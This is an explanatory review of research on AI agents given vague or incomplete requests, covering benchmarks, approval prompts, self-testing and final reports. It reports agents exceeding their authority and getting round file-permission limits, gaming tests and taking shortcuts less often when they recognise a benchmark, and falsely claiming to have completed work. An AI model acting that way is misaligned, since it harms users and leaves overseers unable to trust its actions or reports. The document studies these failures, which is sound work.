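Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should not have acted, it acted and then claimed it hadn't.

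Agents often overstepped an unstated limit even after seeing the reason for it. Among failed runs where that reason appeared only during the work, the agent had already received it in a tool result 74% of the time. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label saying "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

### Should an agent infer limits?

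Some of these results depend on what users can fairly expect of an agent. On one view, an agent is not to blame for breaking a rule that nobody stated. Even careful readers disagree about where the limits lie. In AuthorizationBench, a user asked an LLM agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the LLM agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer counted this as exceeding the LLM agent's authority, but the judging model did not.

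Users also sometimes want more than they ask for. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that users expect but never state. For example, if someone at a medical appointment asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb, the agent may need to let emergency contacts through. Claude sent the calendar invitations because it was willing to go beyond the literal request in the same way.

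Others argue that a competent human assistant would infer limits the user never stated, or check. For example, an assistant who finds a colleague's password while looking for a report knows not to use it, even if nobody has mentioned passwords. Zhang and colleagues cite agency law, under which someone acting on another person's behalf remains subject to that person's control.

The second view is stronger for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. An unwanted exception to Do Not Disturb is easy to remove, but invitations may already have reached the whole team. Before sending them, the agent only needs to recognise that the user hasn't settled the matter, and ask, even if it can't tell exactly where its authority ends. A developer can build in this check even if the user, rather than the agent, is at fault for not being clearer.

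Some limits that seem unstated are in the wording of the request. A user who asks an agent to suggest deletions still decides what to delete, and a user who asks why code is slow hasn't asked the agent to change it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safety check that applies this principle by treating "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

### Clearer instructions and narrower permissions

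Stating the limits can greatly reduce how often an agent exceeds them. *Overeager Coding Agents* compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for a section stating what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code exceeded its authority 17.1% of the time without that section and never with it. The result is encouraging for users, but the researchers see it as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that has been told its limits doesn't have to infer them.

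Huang and colleagues recommend that users state the limits first, then the intended result, then the background. They advise users to specify which data the agent may open, what it may do and which changes need approval. They based this advice on their results but did not test it.

Even a written prohibition doesn't work on every model. Lim and Neo gave agents a task that required editing a read-only file, and some agents changed its permissions or found another way to write to it. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

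Read-only access would have helped in Summer Yue's inbox, because the agent could still have suggested deletions but not carried them out. However, such restrictions take work to maintain. Anthropic describes isolating an agent from the rest of the system as safe, but notes that someone has to configure each new capability and that network access breaks the isolation. Access rights are also too coarse to enforce some limits. A mail server can restrict an agent to company addresses, but it can't determine which colleagues the manager meant by "the team".

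### Approval prompts

A harness can also make the agent get approval before it acts. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, agents exceeded their authority in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three harnesses that were more permissive. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses, so the model alone doesn't explain the gap. But the harnesses may differ in other ways, so the approval step may not explain the whole gap.

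Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe.

In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the explanation that users tire of reviewing prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

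Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of permission prompts by having a second model review potentially risky actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Anything the agent decides to do beyond what the user's messages authorise counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting them all at once.

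In an earlier test, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it too has to infer any limit the user left out.

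## Stopping, checking and reporting the result

An agent that stays within its limits still has to decide when its work is finished. In the sales report example, the model alone made that decision.

### What ends a run

A run normally ends when the model declares the task done, a budget runs out, or an outside check passes. A vague request causes a different problem in each case:

| Ending | What it requires | If the request doesn't define "done" | In the sales-report request |
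|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares the task done | The model's own judgement | The model supplies its own standard | It reports success once the email has gone |
| The budget runs out | A limit on steps, time or money | The run stops wherever it has got to | The copy is tidy, but nobody has received it |
| An outside check passes | A test, or a person who inspects the result | The check covers only what its author thought of | A program confirms that 12 people got an attachment, whatever quarter it covers |

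Huang and colleagues advise users to describe how to tell when a task is complete, because a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change are different outcomes. A manager who writes "look into the error in the sales report" could want any of the three.

The rule for asking the user a question also applies to a last check before stopping, except that a check may miss the fault. Let *d* be the chance that it exposes a fault in time to fix it. With *p* as the agent's confidence in the result, *V* as the value of the fix and *c* as the cost of the check, the check is worth running if

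(1 − p) × d × V > c.

With *d* = 0.5, *V* = 20 and *c* = 0.5, an agent that is 90% confident should run the check, since 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, which is more than *c*. An agent that is 99% confident should stop, since the product falls to 0.1. An overconfident agent will therefore stop too early even if it follows the rule exactly. The value of *d* also depends on the fault, and it is zero if the agent rechecks the formatting when the error is the wrong quarter.

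### Stopping early and running on

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 tasks that take hundreds of steps in a computer terminal, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline. Each run had 90 minutes. A program scored every subtask *k* from 0 to 1 and combined the scores *r_k* using weights *w_k*:

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k.

A run solved the task if *R* reached 0.95. Grok 4.5 did best, solving 28.3% of tasks, and the average was 6.4%. About 31% of all runs scored below 0.05, while most of the rest made progress but didn't finish.

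Of the unsolved runs, 79% were still working when time ran out and 19% had stopped on their own. This breakdown covers 660 runs, although the paper's other totals imply 732 unsolved ones. The timed-out runs were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can complete many correct steps without producing a finished product. However, they adjusted the tasks to be difficult to finish within 90 minutes, so a timeout doesn't prove that an agent was stuck. Rerunning the tasks with a longer limit would help separate slow agents from stuck ones.

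Among the 124 runs that stopped by themselves, 14 scored at least 0.75. The researchers call these "false finishes" and attribute them to weak self-checking. On one task, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, so the task itself may be part of the cause. Most of its score came from hidden tests on harder inputs, and the agents saw only a few simple checks. Other runs clearly stopped too early. Kimi K2.6, for example, stopped by itself at an average score of 0.11.

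Stronger models released since then still sometimes stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for users who find that "a turn ends before the work is done".

### Why self-checking has a limit

Suppose the agent had tested its work before emailing the sales report. It might have checked that the file was the Q3 report, that the headings matched and that the list had 12 addresses. Every test would have passed, because the agent would have based each one on its own reading of the request. Such tests can catch a missing heading or a mistyped address, but not a misreading of the request. If one fails, the agent's fix brings the work closer to what it thinks the manager wants.

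*Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "interpretive lock-in". In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a plan, a program and tests for each of 30 data-processing tasks. At first, 22 of the 30 programs passed their own tests. That number rose to 29 after the model revised its work in response to failed tests, and to 30 after a fuller audit of the plan, program and tests. But no program's output matched the reference output at any stage.

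That zero exaggerates the problem. In the audited version, 18 of the mismatches involved column names or numerical precision that the prompt had not fully specified, and 11 involved requirements the model could have inferred from the prompt. Liu and colleagues also traced 52 unmet requirements in the audited programs that had passed their tests. The model had written no relevant test for 24 of them, and only one had a test that repeated the program's incorrect logic.

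Shared errors were more frequent in engineering simulations. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 programs that agents submitted as finished but that failed independent evaluation. In 28.5% of them, the program and the agent's reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or error. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected test results. The program passed Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

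Writing more tests doesn't necessarily help. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to judge whether other solutions were correct. Some of these programs imposed a restriction that the task didn't justify. In eight of the 16 cases examined, the agent tested its program only on solutions that the restriction allowed, so it never discovered that the program would reject valid alternatives.

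A precise specification reduces the risk of a shared misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) found none when a strong coding agent had precise specifications, but the agent's tests still had gaps. One service had to tie certain records to a user. When the researchers planted a fault that tied them to a login session instead, all the agent's tests passed, but an independent verifier caught the fault.

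### Checks from outside

A check can expose a misreading only if it draws on something other than the agent's interpretation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites static analysers and proof checkers as examples of tools that check code independently of the model's expectations. These tools are good at finding crashes and logical errors, but they can't determine which quarter a manager means in an ambiguous request. The user has to supply that information, perhaps through a test, a sample of the desired output or a quick look at the result.

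*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how much even a very short outside verdict helps an agent. The study used 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, built from the histories of real projects. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code the previous request had left behind. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

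On average, ten models completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains of requests. Agents typically submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. A request that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

The researchers then added one message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and gave the agent one chance to repair the code. Completion rose from 51% to 59%. But because the agents didn't know what they were repairing, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points. More specific feedback worked better. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

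A second model is a poor substitute for such tests. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect programs, and the strict models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

These requests had detailed specifications, so the experiment is better evidence about mistakes in execution than about misreadings. A second agent might do better at spotting an unclear request, provided it doesn't see the first agent's interpretation. Suppose "last quarter" has two possible readings, and each agent independently picks the right one 70% of the time. The second agent will disagree with the first 70% of the time when the first is wrong, which exposes the problem, and 30% of the time when the first is right, which is a false alarm. The harness could ask the user whenever the two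 disagree.

Having a second agent check the report works less well if both agents have the same defaults, because they will then agree on the wrong report. The second agent also needs to see the original request, as the monitoring model in *Failure as a Process* did.

An example from the user may be the easiest way for an agent to check that it has understood a vague request. If the manager had attached a report with the headings "July, August, September", the agent could have compared them with the file it had opened. None of these studies measured how much such examples help.

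### Passing the test without meeting the purpose

An outside check can also mislead if it tests for less than the goal requires. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system improves its score by exploiting gaps in a test without achieving what the test was meant to measure.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined those features, as the written specification required. For a database, for instance, the visible tests covered joining and grouping tables separately, and a hidden test used both in one query. The gap is

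Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the gap still averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although the relationship was loose (R² = 0.21). More attempts did not reliably close the gap.

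Only part of the gap is clearly reward hacking, though Zhao and colleagues treat all of it that way. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply looked up the answers to the visible tests. Other agents built features that worked separately but failed together, which could be ordinary poor engineering. In both cases, a full set of passed tests gives the user only weak evidence that the program works.

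Narrower studies of deliberate shortcuts give very different rates. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview gamed the tests on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when it was told not to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates, because they depend on whether the agent could inspect the tests and on what each study counted as an exploit.

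*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of newer models in environments designed to tempt them into taking shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). A low rate in a test that a model can recognise as a test may therefore understate how often it takes shortcuts in ordinary work. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' research.

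### Reporting work that was not done

peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's shortcuts for errors by the grader, because the model had described its solutions as using different numbers from those in its code. False reports like these hide the other failures from the user.

*MCAIR* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let φ_exec be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not, and let φ_report be 1 if the final report presents the task as complete. The report is unfaithful when

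φ_exec < φ_report.

When a request is vague, the result depends on whose interpretation sets the standard. The sales agent accurately said that it had tidied the Q3 report and sent it to the team. Both values are 1 under the agent's interpretation of the request, but φ_exec is 0 under the manager's. A tool that compares an agent's account with the record of its run can catch invented work, but it would accept this account.

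Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents say how much they have done. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The table shows the results for seven of the models:

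| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews: gap not mentioned | Incomplete reviews: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
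| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Requiring agents to use sub-agents increased the number of files they opened, but in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, the agents still didn't disclose that they were incomplete.

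Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to encourage incomplete work, after simpler collections of files did not reliably produce it. The rates therefore don't apply to all agent work. They suggest that training rewards a convincing report as much as a finished task, but they did not test this.

Coding agents also give many unreliable reports in real sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent said it had ensured that a program's database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables. When users challenged such claims, resolving the problem took an average of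 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

Agents may be much less likely to claim false success when the user can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that, in customer-service tests, agents reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the gap. Confident closing messages also often misled the language models that judged the runs.

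Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. According to an earlier card quoted by Digital Applied (2026), the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 runs in the file reviews, so a low rate of dishonesty in one kind of report may not carry over to another.

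### Listing assumptions in the final report

An accurate final report can also help the user correct a misreading. Suppose the sales agent had saved the tidy copy, left the email as a draft and written: "I took 'last quarter' to mean Q3. The columns in that file run from January to March. I haven't sent it." The manager would have quickly seen the mistake.

If *q* is the probability that the agent acted on the right reading, a list of assumptions raises the chance of a good result to

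q + (1 − q) × s × n × r,

where *s* is the chance that the agent lists the wrong assumption, *n* the chance that the user notices it is wrong, and *r* the chance that someone can still fix the result. With *q* = 0.7, *s* = *n* = 0.8 and *r* = 1, success rises from 70% to about 89%. If the email has already gone, *r* is close to zero, so a final list suits only steps that someone can still undo.

The value of *s* is probably the weakest part, because an agent can't list an assumption it hasn't noticed making. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates agents that ask about a vague research question, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing a gap. Only the first two give the user a question to answer or an assumption to correct.

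An agent may recognize that it has made an assumption and still not ask the user about it. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent turned written briefs into engineering designs and tagged the items it had assumed. Letting it ask questions freely corrected all six remaining misreadings but also produced 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting it to questions about tagged items eliminated those needless questions, but three correct results were lost because the agent didn't ask about items it had tagged. A harness could instead show the user every tagged item.

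Users seem to read lists of an agent's assumptions when an interface displays them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed agents' work alongside a list of requirements and assumptions. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for their own tasks, and three wanted to edit the list and have the agent act on the changes. Developers using Waypoint corrected or added requirements more often when the plan labelled its assumptions. Neither study measured *n*, the chance that a user catches a wrong assumption in a final report.

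A short list of assumptions can also be misleading, because an agent that hasn't noticed any gaps produces the same empty list as one that received a complete request. Two participants in the oversight study worried that an overview with few or no assumptions was probably missing details.

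## How whole systems compare when information is missing

Experiments on planning, memory or reporting examine one part of an agent, but users choose a whole system, which is a model running in a harness. AM-Bench tests whole systems on the same tasks with and without the information they need. Huang and colleagues adapted its 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling a meeting and repairing a Python installation, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has one version with full information and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

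In the full version of one task, the agent is told to count the lines in a text file. In the ambiguous-goal version, it is told to provide "a suitable summary" of the file, and the missing-goal version names the file but contains no request. In a sales-report task, the full version names the authoritative data, the ambiguous-context version mentions only "available task sources", and the missing-context version also omits how to submit the result. In a scheduling task, the full version prohibits opening protected profiles, the ambiguous-constraint version prohibits only clearly secret material, and the missing-constraint version has no such rule.

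| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
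| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

### How each kind of gap causes failure

When the goal was missing, 80.0% of runs neither finished the task nor broke a rule. That is often the right result, since an agent that knows only where a file is has no task to complete. These runs were split between short and long ones, which the average token count doesn't show. The median run with a missing goal used 58,400 tokens, compared with 74,300 with full information, and nearly all the missing-goal runs below their median ended unfinished. The tenth of missing-goal runs with the highest token use each used at least 288,900.

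Agents search more when context is missing. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the actions of one system, GLM-5.3 running in Codex, and found that it called a tool for a distracting source in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of runs with full information.

Missing constraints hardly affect whether agents finish a task, but they do affect whether agents stay within the constraints. Agents completed slightly more tasks with constraints missing than with full information, but every completed run violated a constraint, which a user would not notice from the finished work alone.

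### Scoring agents on rules they could not see

The test's design explains much of the 0.0% result for missing constraints. The evaluator applied the full version's rules even to agents that had never seen them. The missing-constraint version of the scheduling task also includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which is the material the full version prohibits. The tool descriptions differ too. In the full version, one tool is described as exposing protected credentials and "is not needed", while in the missing-constraint version the same tool is described only as getting "the complete validation packet for this task".

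An agent that followed the suggestion in this request would fail. The researchers' instructions for writing the variants allowed such suggestions but didn't require them, so it is unclear how many of the 48 tasks contain one. The result shows that agents use what a request and its tools present as useful. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would open a protected file that nobody had recommended.

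The 33.7% figure for ambiguous constraints is somewhat better evidence, because those requests kept a general prohibition on secret material. But in the scheduling task, the tool descriptions still presented the restricted material as part of submitting the result.

Completion has a similar weakness, because it can depend on following a set procedure. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote an access-log report that passed the content checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had not listed the available tools first and had opened a preview dashboard. The full sales-report request lists such steps and includes a sample summary with regional totals filled in, while the context versions omit both. Some of the drop in completion may therefore come from these omissions rather than from misunderstanding the task.

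The 300-second time limit matters more for the comparison between models than for the comparison between versions. Between 3.9% and 9.5% of runs timed out, and excluding them raises success by at most 3 points without changing the main pattern. But across the six underspecified versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro timed out in 17.5% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for the faster DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### What answers might have recovered

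No user replied to the agents' questions, but Huang and colleagues estimated what replies could have achieved. Let *C* be 1 if a run contains a question and 0 if it doesn't, *J* the run's actual success, and *F* the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. The estimated success is

(1 − C) × J + C × F.

If an agent asked a question and failed, but succeeded in two of its three full-information runs, its score rises from 0 to 2/3. Runs without a question keep their original score.

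| Version | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These estimates assume that the reply supplies everything the request left out, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. They also ignore any rules the agent broke before it asked. Agents in the Ambig-SWE experiments did worse with a user's answers than with full information from the start, so the estimates are probably too high for the questions the agents did ask. But agents might have asked more often if someone had been there to answer.

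Neither objection undermines the finding about constraints. When constraints were unclear or absent, agents asked for clarification in about one run in twenty, so even perfect answers would have changed little.

### Are vague requests or incomplete ones worse?

In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous wording did, whether the problem was in the goal, context or constraints. In LHAW, however, Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases hurt Gemini 3 Flash's performance more than deletions did, and often led to confident errors. Missing information still lowered success more in AM-Bench when a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict.

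The two benchmarks remove different amounts of information. LHAW deletes particular details from a request but leaves a task described, and it discards cases where the deletion changes the task. AM-Bench can delete the whole goal and still require the original result. Unsurprisingly, an agent does worse with no goal than with a vague one.

The agents' behaviour is more consistent across the two studies than their scores are. With an ambiguous goal, GLM-5.3 in Codex called a tool that served a different goal in 72.8% of runs and omitted the required final action in 26.1%. With a missing goal, the figures were 27.2% and 71.7%. (The first measure covers only 27 of the 48 tasks, and the second covers 46.) This agent mostly acted on a different goal when the wording was ambiguous and stopped short when the goal was missing. This fits the confident errors in LHAW, but a success rate doesn't distinguish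 a wrong action from a halt. In the estimate above that gives agents credit for their questions, they score 5 points higher with missing goals than with ambiguous ones.

Even in the estimate, success is lower with missing context than with ambiguous context. Two exceptions were DeepSeek V4 Pro and the NullClaw harness, where observed success was higher with missing context by 0.9 and 6.7 points respectively. For constraints, the comparison is hard to interpret because of the invitations to use restricted material. Neither benchmark therefore supports a general rule. For a user worried about wrong actions, a phrase like "last quarter" is a greater concern than a request that plainly lacks a goal, because an agent can read the phrase without noticing a problem.

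### Rankings that change with the request

The model that performed best with full information did not perform best when information was missing. The first column of figures below averages each model's results over the four harnesses, and the other columns also average over the six underspecified versions.

| Model | Success, full information | Success, underspecified | At least one of three runs | All three runs |
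|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 21.0% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 32.4% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models, Luna and Sol, fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom when information was missing. They more often stopped with the task unfinished and time left (64.1% of underspecified runs for Luna and 59.6% for Sol, against 50.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash). In some of those runs the model may have sensibly declined to guess, which this score would penalize. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average success rate, but GLM-5.3 was slightly more likely to succeed all three times in three attempts.

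Harness averages are an even less reliable guide. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses on underspecified tasks (16.2%), yet GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest score of all 20 systems (30.6%). GPT-5.6-Luna scored 4.9% in the same harness. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's by 8.1. Codex led OpenClaw by 1.5 points on average, but did better on only 24 of the 48 tasks and worse on 19.

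Some models and agent frameworks may work badly together. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 35.4% of OpenClaw runs where it had full information, compared with 81.3% in NanoBot, so its poor results on vague requests in OpenClaw don't necessarily come from how it handles vagueness.

The best harness also depends on whether anyone is available to answer. Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for agents in the other three harnesses. NullClaw trailed Codex by 2.3 points when nobody replied, but led it by 6.4 points with the estimated answers.

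### Everyday tasks in messy workspaces

AM-Bench covers five models, and stronger ones have appeared since. ShellBench tests newer models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. Koc (2026) announced it for the OpenClaw project on 24 November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. The first version of the study reported 53,100 attempts by 12 models, and a December revision reports 84,600 attempts by 19.

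Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *ShellBench* on patterns in more than 10 million real requests. They put much of the necessary information in the user's files instead of deleting information from requests. The median request is 43 words long, and the median workspace for the 90 tasks graded by a language model has 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how agents handle requests whose missing details they can find in the workspace.

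An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. On average, 42.9% of attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. The next table gives the pass rates of the five best models, averaged over five harnesses, and shows where each model did best and worst:

| Model | Average | Best harness | Worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|
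| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | Pi (65.3%) | Claude Code (55.4%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | Hermes (65.3%) | OpenClaw and Codex (60.0%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | Hermes (64.7%) | Claude Code (53.2%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | Pi and Hermes (60.6%) | Claude Code (56.6%) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | Codex (63.7%) | Claude Code (54.1%) |

Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the choice of model affected scores much more than the choice of harness. The best and worst models in a harness were typically 47.9 points apart, while the best and worst harnesses for a model were typically 8.3 points apart. Among the five best models, these gaps were 7.9 and 9.6 points. Comparing only top scorers was bound to narrow the first gap, but someone choosing among leading models still has about as much to gain from the harness as from the model. The amount of reasoning can matter more than either.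 GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest effort setting and 66.4% at its highest, which was the best pass rate of any model at its highest effort setting.

The pass rates understate how often the agents reached the right decision. In the restaurant task, an old listing shows one venue as open, although an email confirms that a private party has booked it. Agents chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent didn't name all the files that supported the choice. The request asked for those files, so the failures are real, but a user might not mind them much. Of the 100 tasks, 77 have a requirement of this kind.

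Other failures would matter more. Among attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% failed a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email. That figure may be an overestimate. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, and when people rechecked 17 of the safety failures it reported, they agreed with 10. In another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a requirement that the agent's plan account for a school pickup, which an agent could fail by leaving the pickup out.

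### Right answers without the facts

A success rate can also overstate how well an agent performs. In *EA-BENCH*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave nine models 63 tasks from office work and personal errands, along with 169 versions containing missing, superfluous or conflicting information. A simulated user answered the models' questions using a fixed list of facts. The researchers scored whether each result was correct and whether the agent had obtained the facts it needed. They call a result that meets both conditions "grounded".

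On the 33 easier tasks, flawed instructions lowered the pass rate by 5.3 to 24.5 points, depending on the model. Of the results that passed despite flawed instructions, 22.7% were not grounded. The table shows five of the models on 23 of the easier tasks, in the mildest condition with missing information:

| Model | Correct | Correct and grounded | Facts requested per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 82.6% | 1.0 |
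| Hy4 | 78.3% | 56.5% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.3% | 52.2% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 43.5% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.2% | 26.1% | 0.3 |

Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash have almost equal scores in the first column, but Gemini obtained all the facts it needed in only 10 of its 18 correct results, while Astra did so in all 19. An agent that guesses would give the same answer to a user with a different preference. Xu and colleagues treat ungrounded results as guesses, although an agent could sometimes have inferred the right answer from part of the evidence.

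Agents also resolved uncertain points to the user's disadvantage. In a camping task, it was unclear whether to count the sleeping pads that a friend had conditionally promised to bring. GPT-5.5 did not count them and ordered four. Hy4 charged a payment card the user had not confirmed. Neither model asked a question, though both had completed the same tasks correctly when given full information. On the easier tasks, all nine models made fewer requests for facts in their failed runs, on average, than the tasks required.

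The models less often made the opposite mistake of asking for something already in the files. One task file said that a credit was "currently effective", and Astra asked whether it was still pending. Kimi K3 asked for a delivery address that was in the file. With full instructions, Astra requested an average of only 0.2 facts per task, and the other models requested almost none.

The results on the 30 harder tasks are much weaker evidence. Most models scored so low with full information that flawed instructions could not lower their scores much. Five of the nine models also have identical average scores and identical numbers of tool calls in all three missing-information conditions. This is very unlikely to happen by chance and suggests a fault in the runs or the records.

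### What users report

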